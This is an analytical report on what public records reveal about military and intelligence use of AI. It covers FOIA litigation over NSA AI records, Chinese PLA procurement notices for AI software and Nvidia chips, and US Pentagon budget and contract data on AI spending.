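The most recent public report on progress is from June 2025, when Mealey's (*Parties*, 2025) reported that the parties in two lawsuits over AI at the Pentagon and the NSA were negotiating the requests or had begun producing records. One of these lawsuits is almost certainly the ACLU's. The ACLU (2024) lists its case as ongoing, but it last updated that page in May 2024, before any records were released. It is therefore unclear how many of the roadmaps and studies the NSA has handed over, or how heavily it redacted them.

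### The joint evaluation

One item on the list has become public in some form. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General began evaluating the NSA's use of AI in August 2020. It later dropped that project in favour of a joint one with the NSA's inspector general, according to a memo it sent to officials. The two offices announced the joint evaluation in August 2021 and finished it on 17 October 2022.

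The report was classified, but the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) gave a short unclassified summary. The NSA had taken steps to bring AI into its interception work but needed to improve its inventory of AI capabilities and its rules on documenting AI tools. The evaluators made two recommendations to the NSA and one to the Pentagon, whose central AI office had fallen short in its reports to Congress.

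In 2024 the ACLU complained that the public had no access to any version of the full *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General. The office's page for the report still labels it classified, but now links to a copy in the office's FOIA reading room. The office must have posted that copy after the ACLU sued, and the lawsuit may have prompted the release, though the page gives no reason.

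The finding about the inventory also points to a limit on what FOIA can produce. If the NSA did not have a complete list of its AI tools in 2022, a judge could not have ordered it to release one.

Inspector-general reports are still among the more promising records to seek from a secretive agency, because inspectors have already looked for problems. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, sued for another NSA inspector-general report, dated September 2021. According to POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules*, the released version showed that the agency had continued to break rules on searching Americans' communications.

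### How the exemptions work together

An intelligence agency can usually withhold the same passage both as classified information under FOIA Exemption 1 and under a secrecy statute through Exemption 3. The NSA's statute does not require it to show that release would cause harm, so a plaintiff can persuade a judge that a passage should never have been classified and still lose.

The two grounds often rest on the same facts. In a case about the purchase of Americans' private data, ODNI argued under both exemptions that the records would reveal intelligence sources and methods. The judge called its reasons "similar", according to the Department of Justice's *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025).

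In a Glomar response, an agency uses these exemptions to refuse to confirm or deny that records exist. In 2010, after a cyberattack on Google, EPIC asked the NSA for its communications with the company, and the NSA gave a Glomar response. An appeals court upheld the response in 2012, accepting that even confirming or denying that records existed could reveal something about the NSA's activities. A similar request today about the NSA's dealings with an AI developer could easily get the same response.

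An agency generally loses the right to give a Glomar response once it has officially acknowledged that the records exist. Nakasone's remarks were useful to the ACLU because the NSA could hardly refuse to say whether a 60-day study existed after its director had talked about it. The agency could still acknowledge the study and withhold its contents.

### Why judges usually accept the agency's word

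FOIA lets judges decide for themselves whether an exemption applies and read the disputed records in private. In national security cases, though, they normally rely on a sworn declaration from a senior official. They give the declaration substantial weight if it is reasonably specific and plausible and nothing in the record contradicts it or suggests bad faith.

Judges defer partly because they have little basis for predicting what a foreign intelligence service could learn from a document, and they cannot undo a mistaken release. The plaintiff's lawyers can offer little help because they have to dispute the description of a page they have not seen. But the official who signs the declaration works for the agency that the page might embarrass, so deference is hardest to justify when the record concerns the agency's own failings. Deference is not automatic, and ODNI won only part of what it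 asked for in the 2025 case.

The government has clear reasons to keep details of a tool that identifies speakers by voice secret. If people under surveillance learned that it worked badly in a certain language or over a certain app, they could switch to that language or app. Details of the training data might help an adversary deceive the system. The government also argues, as the Pentagon did over Maven, that facts that look harmless individually can be revealing in combination. The Supreme Court accepted a version of that argument in *CIA v. Sims* in 1985.

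The ACLU replies that officials have already described much of this work when it suited them. In its request, the ACLU (2024) cited public statements that the NSA uses AI to identify speakers, transcribe speech and summarise raw intelligence. ODNI has also promised transparency in its ethical principles for AI. The NSA collects the communications of Americans who are in contact with foreign targets, and the ACLU warns that a faulty lead could put someone on a watchlist or even result in a wrongful arrest. It argues that the public cannot debate the safeguards without knowing what they are.

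The government has the better argument for withholding the error rates of particular tools, but the ACLU has the better argument for releasing rules and safeguards. The NSA's inspector general published a significant criticism in a few sentences without naming any tool, so the NSA should be able to release at least parts of its privacy assessments in the same way.

### The 2024 memorandum

Federal agencies publish inventories of many of their AI systems, but the intelligence agencies are exempt, as FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit* noted. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for a separate memorandum on national security uses, and he signed that memorandum in October 2024. An accompanying framework required agencies to compile an annual inventory of their "high-impact" uses of AI, including those on classified systems. They had to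 record each use's purpose, its expected benefits and risks, and how they managed those risks.

This duty addressed a weakness that the inspectors general had found at the NSA two years earlier, but it did little to improve public access. The White House published the framework and the memorandum, except for a classified annex, but agencies were to send their inventories to the president's national security adviser. The adviser works with the National Security Council, which an appeals court ruled in 1996 is not an agency under FOIA. A requester would have to ask each intelligence agency for its own copy, which the agency could try to withhold under Exemptions 1 and 3.

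President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025 and told officials to review the measures taken under it. The revocation did not by itself cancel the memorandum, and it is uncertain whether the inventory requirement still applies in late 2026.

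## What the Chinese military's procurement notices reveal

China's military, the PLA, is secretive about most of its technology, but it has advertised openly for AI software, drones and chips for years. Some of its notices specify what a deepfake system or a satellite tracker must be able to do. Foreign researchers have collected thousands of these notices, and the largest studies come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The notices are good evidence of what the PLA wants and which companies it deals with, but much weaker evidence of what it has working.

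### Why the PLA advertises

The PLA opened a public website for weapons procurement in January 2015. According to Shine, a Shanghai news site, the aims were to integrate civilian and military industry, remove barriers to procurement and increase competition. IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent* described the website as a way to help private companies enter the defence market.

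The PLA needs companies outside the state-owned defence conglomerates for AI. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), these conglomerates have long dominated Chinese defence but have struggled to develop the technologies the military now wants. A software company with no military contacts cannot bid for a job it hasn't heard of and, like an American bidder, cannot price a job that the buyer describes too vaguely.

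Companies have good reasons to bid even for small jobs. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) explains that doing well on a public contract may give a supplier access to invitation-only work that the PLA never advertises. Registered military suppliers can also receive subsidies.

The military also restricts who can see its procurement material, and some tender documents evidently go only to approved parties. In March 2024 it punished a tendering agency, China Far East International Tendering Company, for forwarding large amounts of procurement material by WeChat and email. Global Times (2024) reported that the company had also kept classified documents on ordinary computers. The military revoked the company's qualification and barred units from signing new contracts with it, according to South China Morning Post's *China's military disqualifies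 procurement company for 'serious risks' of leaked secrets*.

The same procurement network also publishes penalties. SecurityWeek's *China's Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans* describes research that used these announcements, along with company disclosures and press reports, to identify at least 21 penalties for bidding misconduct between 2021 and 2026. A list of past AI contract winners may therefore include companies that have since been banned.

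### How a notice becomes data

Analysts work mainly with award notices and requests for proposals, which in China often include a budget and a deadline. About three-quarters of the award notices in the 2025 CSET study gave a price, and most listed up to three bidders.

Some notices specify what the military wants to buy. On 22 January 2025 the Logistics Support Department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, announced that it intended to buy a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. It asked for "genuine licensed products", according to Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*. Other notices are vague about the work being funded. Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 in November 2023 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm", a title that doesn't indicate what the algorithm does.

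The 2025 study details its method for picking out AI contracts from a much larger collection. Suppose a PLA unit has posted an award for a "drone swarm simulation server". The first step is a search for any of several hundred Chinese terms, such as "neural network", "speech recognition" or "swarm", and this notice would pass because it contains "swarm". The notice's title is then checked against a longer list of keywords, some pointing towards AI and some away from it. Separately, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini classifies the notice using the study's definition of AI-related. The result stands if the two methods agree; otherwise, a person reads the notice and decides.

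This procedure saves a lot of work because people read closely only the disputed cases and a sample of the rest, but a mistake that both methods make will usually go uncorrected. The definition is also broad. It covers anything that "may involve" the development or use of AI, including hardware that could run it and the collection or labelling of data, but excludes medical systems. The second keyword list includes words as general as "data", "server" and "analysis". The totals therefore include many purchases that most people would call ordinary computing.

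The language model then extracts the project title, price, winner and other bidders from each notice, and the researchers check a sample by hand. A state conglomerate may bid through dozens of subsidiaries, so in the last step McFaul and colleagues use company websites and business registries to credit each subsidiary's contracts to its parent. This reduced 439 names with at least two awards to 338 organisations. Jack Poulson had to do much the same with Project Maven's American suppliers.

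Ownership is harder to establish in China, and the study relied on what companies said about themselves. It classed companies that reported no state ownership as "nontraditional vendors". One of these, iFlytek Digital, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. iFlytek itself has links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to the study, many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

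### Who wins the contracts

In its first large study, published in 2021, CSET picked out 343 contracts for AI-related equipment from more than 66,000 procurement records published in 2020, and identified 273 suppliers. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, and only 8 per cent were named in US export controls or sanctions.

That study put AI at about 1.9 per cent of public PLA contracts awarded between April and November 2020. The 343 contracts are about 0.5 per cent of 66,000 records, so the 1.9 per cent must have been calculated from a smaller total, presumably contracts awarded rather than every document collected. The researchers also estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military. They extrapolated that figure, and the contracts in public notices add up to far less.

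The 2025 study is much larger, covering 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024 for contracts won by 1,560 organisations. The 2,090 notices that gave a price add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year, so these contracts are a tiny part of its budget.

The authors examined the 338 organisations with at least two awards more closely.

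| Type of supplier | Organisations | Value of priced contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Old suppliers still win the most valuable contracts. China Electronics Technology Group, a state conglomerate that makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned enterprise. But nontraditional vendors won 764, more than either of the other groups, and two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. Among them, iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20 contracts, including one for a system to process and translate speech.

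The names of the universities that won contracts may be the most useful information in the notices for people outside China. Northwestern Polytechnical won 33, which is unsurprising because it is one of seven universities with close ties to the defence industry. East China Normal University won five, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. An Australian think tank's guide to the military links of Chinese universities had listed East China Normal as low risk. A foreign university checking a possible research partner could therefore learn things from these notices that are not in the guide.

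McFaul and colleagues' conclusion that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI purchases needs more caution. They counted 1,039 award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 per cent, though they report it as 16 per cent. The value of the awards rose more slowly, by 12.5 per cent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. A set of contracts from January to April 2023 is missing, so full years cannot be compared. PLA units may have bought more AI, or they may only have advertised more of what they bought.

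The authors also conclude that the win rates challenge the idea that state-owned enterprises face little competition. State-owned enterprises won 63 per cent of the contracts on which the data recorded them as bidders, and nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent. However, the authors acknowledge that many losing bids are missing, because a notice names at most three bidders. The comparison also covers only organisations that had won at least twice, which leaves out roughly 2,000 bidders that never won. If most of those were small private companies, the true success rate for such companies would be much lower.

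### What the PLA asks for

Award notices show who sells to the PLA, but requests for proposals (RFPs) are better evidence of what it is trying to build. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs from 2023 and 2024, translated them with a language model and read a large subset themselves. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

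Many of the requests address problems that the PLA would face in a war with the United States. Several units wanted AI to detect submarines in sonar data or to track ships by combining readings from different sensors. Others asked for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit. One request for proposals called for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Many requests were for decision-support software, which researchers link to the PLA's doubts about its officers' judgement.

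Some of the most detailed requests concerned propaganda and surveillance. One described an "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, and tools to replace people's faces and heads in videos. Another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. A surveillance request for proposals specified cameras that could identify a person with up to 97 per cent accuracy from a photograph taken 60 degrees to the side.

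Like the minimum detection rate in the hypothetical Lantern RFP, the 97 per cent figure is only a requirement. The study has no test results and says it cannot determine whether the proposals produced workable systems that the PLA adopted.

Small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, suggest that many of the projects were experiments. None of the documents was for a major weapons system. The authors infer that the PLA wants to try many ideas quickly and expects some to fail. That is a sensible reading, though the same budgets and deadlines would also suit routine purchases of existing software.

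The wording of the RFPs is also sometimes ambiguous. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean an object a sensor is trying to detect, so a request for "space target detection" might be about attacking satellites or only tracking them. In some of the space requests, "algorithm" might refer to ordinary orbital mechanics with no AI. Probasco and colleagues explain these problems and say they included doubtful cases. They did not count requests by technique or military task, because many RFPs were too vague or covered several at once. Their study can therefore show that the PLA asked for a deepfake library, but not how its interest in deepfakes compares with its interest in submarines.

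### DeepSeek by name

Chinese requests for proposals sometimes name the AI model, which American contract notices usually leave out. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. By contrast, the Pentagon's notices for the Maven Smart System did not mention Claude.

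Private companies had won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells servers built around Huawei processors. Writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Cheung and Lau took the contract as a sign that the PLA wants AI that runs on Chinese hardware.

By one estimate, the procurement platform publishes about 25,000 notices a day, which would make the DeepSeek documents a tiny fraction of its output. That rate is hard to reconcile with CSET's 2021 collection, whose 66,000 records would amount to less than three days of notices. The platform may have grown enormously, or the two counts may cover different things. Either way, it is unclear what share of the PLA's advertised purchases any of these studies has captured.

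Cheung and Lau also read Chinese military journals, which, unlike the notices, contain arguments about whether the models work. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology praised DeepSeek for needing less computing power than rival systems. Specialists at an artillery academy were more critical, saying that its R1 model was too large for small drones and that the more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Other evaluators complained of unstable response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions. These are published opinions about early models, but they come closer to evidence of performance than anything in a tender.

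Later requests were more ambitious. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published in April 2026, describes a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui province for a system to train cyber specialists. The system had to connect to DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August 2025 another unit wanted a DeepSeek system that could translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. A language model could do some of these jobs easily, and a request to "integrate" one could mean anything from a chat window to a system that plans attacks.

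### Nvidia chips in the records

The most contested studies concern chips. The United States began restricting sales of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since added more rules. It also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology, and it seldom grants one. Procurement notices let outsiders check whether Chinese military buyers were still looking for the restricted chips.

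WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, reviewed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It identified 374 suppliers. More than 540 of the records named a particular chip. Nvidia's A100 appeared in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The A800 was a version of the A100 that Nvidia could legally sell in China for about a year before the rules changed.

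The buyers included the Rocket Force, the Air Force and the PLA's cyber units. In January 2024 one cyber unit sought servers that could run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 computers at the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015. Some units wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase would look domestic.

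The Chinese military can also rent computing power. The PLA's logistics force agreed to pay about $2.8 million for computing time from Paratera, a commercial computing company. The chips could stay in a civilian data centre while the military used them remotely, so customs officers would have no shipment to the PLA to stop.

In its 2026 review *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, the Washington nonprofit C4ADS examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. These buyers were not PLA units, and their connections to the military are sometimes remote. One of the four examples is networking equipment for a hospital's AI platform at Peking University, which C4ADS describes as having "indirect ties" to the defence industry. Another is a tender that a maritime university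 had not yet awarded.

A more direct case appeared in November 2026, when Reuters published *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). The article reported that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought two H200 chips for about $123,000. The university is on the US Entity List and researches missiles and military aircraft, but the chips were for its management school. Its cybersecurity school had also rented two servers with eight H200s each. The records contained little about where the chips came from or where the rented servers were.

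These numbers are small by the standards of commercial AI. According to McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s in May 2025 to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba for research on electromagnetic and infrared signals. Sixteen H100s can comfortably run those models, but leading AI companies train their largest models on many thousands of chips. The notices are evidence that military units want American chips for particular jobs. They do not reveal a PLA project to train a frontier model, though such a project would probably not appear in a public tender.

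### From a request to a working system

The records show suppliers agreeing to deliver the chips, but not the final delivery, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*. They therefore support a slightly weaker claim than the title of WireScreen's announcement, which says that the PLA "has been acquiring" the chips. John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, nevertheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military.

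The dispute is partly about how far along a purchase has to be before it counts. The table sets out the stages.

| Stage | What an outsider can conclude | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Request for proposals | A unit wanted the item | Nobody bids, or the unit cancels |
| Award notice | A supplier agreed to provide it | The supplier fails to deliver, or delivers something else |
| Delivery | The unit has the item | It does not work well enough to use |
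| Regular use | The item is part of the unit's work | It may still perform badly in combat |

Public notices normally cover only the first two stages. Purchases can fail at the first stage, since WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers. A single purchase may also produce a notice of intent, a call for bids and an award notice, so the 540 records may represent fewer than 540 purchases.

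An award is much better evidence than a request because, as Baptista notes, Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner. After so many awards over so many years, it would be very surprising if none of the chips had arrived. Costello is therefore very probably right that the PLA has some restricted Nvidia chips, but "irrefutably" is too strong because the records don't cover delivery. They also can't show how many chips the PLA has.

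Possession of a restricted chip also does not prove that anyone broke the export rules. According to a Reuters story, Nvidia said that the products in an earlier set of Chinese tenders had been widely available before the restrictions, and that the tenders did not show any violation by its partners. Reuters could not determine whether the sellers had used old stock. The same uncertainty affects WireScreen's total of 177 records for the A100, because its data begins in 2019, before the 2022 ban.

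Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for proposals for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, which count against any claim that the PLA does not want these chips. But they also found many requirements to use domestic technology, and they concede that their data cannot show how widely the PLA uses American chips. One section of their article is headed "The PLA is acquiring advanced U.S. chips", although its evidence consists of requests. The article came out two days before a House committee was due to discuss tighter chip controls, so the difference between wanting chips and having them mattered a good deal.

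Later accounts also tend to state the findings more strongly. *China's Military AI Wish List* describes requests. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises a later magazine article by the same three researchers, says that the PLA "is testing" AI for drones, cyber defence and target acquisition. That may well be true, but a call for bids is evidence only of a request. Congress's US-China commission used a more defensible verb in its annual report of November 2026, saying that China was "seeking" to evade the controls, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

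Evidence that the PLA actually uses a technology usually has to come from sources other than procurement notices. Sichuan Tengden, a private company that won six contracts in the 2025 study, makes a combat drone called the TB-001. The PLA has flown it on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan, which shows that the drone works. Outsiders can't observe software in use this way. If the PLA adopted the deepfake library it asked for, they might find out only by detecting one of the fakes.

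### Restricted access

China has made this research harder. In May 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had limited or cut off foreign access to several kinds of database in the preceding months. According to a summary by investingLive, these covered procurement documents, company registrations, patents and academic journals. The newspaper said that American think-tank reports based on such sources had alarmed senior officials. Schneider and Zhang (2023) noted in the newsletter ChinaTalk that research on how the PLA obtained semiconductors was one of the triggers.

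CSET was one of the think tanks named. In *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid*, CSET confirmed that it had received notice in March 2023 of changes to its access to China's main database of academic papers, and said it would carry on. Its researchers argued in Time that the restrictions would backfire, because foreign governments with less data would be more inclined to assume the worst about China. Beijing was apparently concerned that its rivals were learning too much. The studies of chip purchases suggest that this concern was reasonable, because American officials can use the names of suppliers to decide whom to sanction.

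Research continued after the restrictions, with both later CSET studies using notices from 2023 and 2024, but the restrictions made it harder to check. CSET put the contract data for its 2021 study on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone could look for mistakes. By 2026 the RFPs behind *China's Military AI Wish List* were no longer accessible online. For that reason, and because the material was sensitive, Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents. A reader who doubts their translation of "target" cannot simply look up the original, though they invited readers with questions to contact them.

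Some records are still accessible. Northwestern Polytechnical posted its purchase of the two H200 chips on its website in October 2026, and a reporter found the post within three weeks.

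## Budget documents and spending data on US military AI

The Pentagon publishes thousands of pages every year on what it wants to spend and why, whereas China publishes little about its military budget beyond the total. Anyone can therefore look up how much the Pentagon has requested for a particular AI programme, but its total spending on AI is much harder to work out.

### One programme, line by line

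Alpha-1 is a Pentagon programme that pays for data, software tools, computing power and AI models for the whole military to share. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists the research lines in the budget request for fiscal 2027, including one for Alpha-1.

| Item | Entry | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Programme number | 0604133D8Z | "06" stands for research and development, "D8Z" for the Office of the Secretary of Defense |
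| Title | Alpha-1 Development Activities | |
| Stage | System development and demonstration | A later stage than basic research or early prototypes |
| Fiscal 2025 | $48.5 million | Actual figure |
| Fiscal 2026 | $645.9 million | $395.9 million from the annual budget and $250 million from the tax and spending law of July 2025 |
| Fiscal 2027 | $1,469.8 million | A request for $969.8 million in the annual budget and $500 million in a separate bill |

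A reader who wants a description of the work has to find the programme's research exhibit, known as an R-2, in one of the Pentagon's justification books. The Joint Staff's volume of the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), for example, opens with a 29-page exhibit for a command-and-control programme that would cost $28.3 million in fiscal 2027. The first page gives the cost of each project up to fiscal 2031 and the programme's mission. Later pages set out plans for the current year and the next.

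The 29-page exhibit can still leave a reader unsure what the money buys. One heading lists a single sum of $7.9 million in 2027 for technical assessments, exercises with allies and work with universities. The plans for 2027 also repeat much of the text for 2026 word for word.

HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* summarises the Alpha-1 exhibit from the fiscal 2026 budget, in which the Pentagon asked for $582.6 million for two projects. Project 081 covers staff training and shared AI services, such as labelled data and testing tools. Project 773 includes a "Frontier AI" initiative, in which officials run trials with generative AI companies and arrange bulk purchases of their models for networks at several levels of classification. The project also pays for a cloud service with an unclassified workspace that supports operations in Ukraine and a classified one for AUKUS, the defence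 partnership with Australia and Britain.

This is good evidence that by mid-2025 the Pentagon planned to buy commercial generative AI for classified work. However, the summary names no company or model and gives no test results.

The sums for Alpha-1 grew thirtyfold in two years, but some of the growth was probably older work moved under a new heading. HigherGov describes Project 773 as a "realignment" as well as an expansion. A budget line for demonstrations by the Chief Digital and AI Office fell from $330.3 million to $14.1 million in the same year that Alpha-1 grew by almost $600 million.

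### The totals up to fiscal 2027

In its budget summaries, the Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion for AI for each of fiscal 2024 and 2025. For fiscal 2026 it highlighted a different category, autonomy and autonomous systems, and asked for $13.4 billion for it.

The request for fiscal 2027 was far larger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the Pentagon sought $1.1 trillion in discretionary funding, which Congress approves every year, and another $350 billion in mandatory funding. It hoped to get the mandatory funding through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts $102.5 billion of the mandatory funding under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". An attachment lists the budget lines that would contain this money.

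| Request | Amount | Title of the budget line |
|---|---|---|
| Drone dominance | $53.6 billion | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $29.5 billion | Major Equipment, OSD |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $12.3 billion | Defense Information Systems Agency |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $4.2 billion | Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | Multi-Domain Joint Operations |
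| AI "pace-setting projects" | $0.5 billion | Alpha-1 Development Activities |

The $46 billion infrastructure programme would replace scattered clusters of AI chips with computing centres in the United States and abroad, many of them government-owned, and with small portable ones for use in the field. The overview describes the programme in one paragraph, which mentions a "strategic training core" but doesn't give the number of chips, their locations or the suppliers. A summary is bound to be shorter than a full exhibit, but this is very little information about a programme more than 1,600 times the size of the Joint Staff's.

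### Why the totals are not comparable

The Pentagon's AI budget figures of $1.8 billion and, two years later, $102.5 billion cover different things, so they don't show that its AI spending grew more than fiftyfold. More than half of the second figure is for drones, including $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones and $13.5 billion for "contested logistics", such as leased sites and thousands of container platforms. Only some of this equipment will use AI. The Pentagon also describes the drone money as a "multi-year investment", so comparing it with a single year's request exaggerates the growth.

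Other totals include different categories of spending. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported $58.5 billion for AI together with joint command and control. The slides in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) have no separate figure for AI, but they give the $53.6 billion for drones and $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, a total of about $74 billion. ExecutiveGov reported that this was triple the fiscal 2026 level, which would have been about $25 billion. That is nearly twice the $13.4 billion the Pentagon had published for autonomy in 2026, presumably because the newer category is broader.

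AI is also part of larger programmes, and the Pentagon does not always price it separately. The $20.6 billion includes the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Its software is essential, but most people would call the purchase an aircraft. According to HigherGov's *Digital Warfare Office*, the Navy requested $151.3 million in fiscal 2026 for its digital warfare programme, which combines AI with secure communications and decision-support tools.

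A programme that is mostly about AI can also have a title that doesn't mention it. The research list for fiscal 2027 includes $2.1 billion for "JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities". JADC2, or Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is an effort to connect the military's sensors and commanders. HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities* identifies the Pentagon's AI office as the programme's leader. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, which summarises a DefenseScoop article, describes a request of more than $2 billion for command-and-control licences and support, including over $1.5 billion for Palantir's Maven Smart System. This is probably the same money. If so, the detailed budget papers give a minimum for Maven's share, which the combined $2.3 billion figure for Maven and the Joint Fires Network does not show.

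A search of budget titles for "artificial intelligence" would miss that line, as well as $41.8 billion of the $46 billion for AI infrastructure. Defence Blog, a military news site, reported a request of only $4.2 billion, the portion with AI in its title. A search for the letters "AI" would also pick up $668.6 million for "Acquisition Integration and Interoperability (AI2)", whose initials don't stand for artificial intelligence.

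Titles can give a false impression of cuts, too. Three Army research lines with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their names together received $68.2 million in fiscal 2026. The 2027 request includes no money for any of them. The Army may have cancelled the work, but it may well have moved the work into other lines, given how much AI money the Pentagon was seeking elsewhere.

Classified programmes account for $58.7 billion of the $343.7 billion requested for research in fiscal 2027, or about 17 per cent. The list gives only lump sums for them, so outsiders cannot tell even roughly how much is for AI. Secrecy also affects lines with public titles. Multi-Domain Joint Operations, for example, would grow from $3.3 million to $2.4 billion in one year, almost entirely because of "AI-enabled deterrence". The overview describes this only as money to "accelerate disruptive capabilities",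 with the details classified.

### The intelligence budget

The public knows even less about AI spending by the intelligence agencies. The government divides intelligence spending into a National Intelligence Program, which covers agencies such as the CIA and much of the NSA's work, and a Military Intelligence Program for the armed forces. It publishes a total for each ($76.5 billion and $29.8 billion for fiscal 2024) but no figure for AI within either.

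A few military intelligence lines appear in the Pentagon's research list. One, for the Chief Digital and AI Office, had $10.3 million in fiscal 2025. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* describes Project Maven as a key part of that line and notes that the specific plans for it are classified. The line has no money in fiscal 2026 or 2027, but Maven plainly did not end. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models, does not publish its budget.

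### Counting the contracts

Contract data record what the Pentagon has agreed to buy, rather than what it asks for in its budgets. For *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a Brookings Institution analysis, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched the whole federal government for contracts whose descriptions included "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They used data from Leadership Connect, a company that collects federal contracts. They had made similar searches for reports in 2022 and 2024.

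| Report | Contracts dated | Contracts | Money obligated | Potential value | Defence share of potential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 76% |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 95% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 98.9% |

Obligated money is money the government has committed to pay. The potential value is the most the contracts could be worth if agencies used every option and placed every order they allow. In the 2026 data, agencies had committed $7.2 billion, less than 8 per cent of the potential value. A headline about "$92 billion in AI contracts" would overstate the commitments by a factor of almost 13. The amount actually spent may be lower than $7.2 billion, since agencies pay suppliers as the work proceeds and sometimes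 cancel commitments.

The gap is so wide because most of the potential value lies in contracts that price each order separately. An agency can set a high ceiling on such a contract at no immediate cost, as the Army did with Palantir's main Maven contract. Denford and colleagues nevertheless describe the Pentagon's $90.7 billion in potential value as 98.9 per cent of federal AI "spend". The Pentagon's share of the number of contracts is lower, at 1,319 of 1,743, or about 76 per cent. Defence accounts for most of the total on either measure, but a few very large ceilings could explain much of the difference between the two shares.

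The three periods differ in length, but the monthly rate also grew. The searches found about 24 new contracts a month in the second period and 58 a month in the third. Some of the report's other figures are inconsistent. It counts 657 defence contracts in the 2024 data, which contained only 489 contracts in total. It also says the Pentagon's potential value rose by 1,605 per cent, from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion, but that is a rise of about 2,000 per cent.

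The search relies on descriptions written by officials, so it would miss a contract for "software licenses" or "data analytics" even if the product were entirely AI. It may also count contracts that mention AI but are mostly for something else. Agencies may have used the term more often as it became fashionable, which would make AI purchases appear to grow faster than they did.

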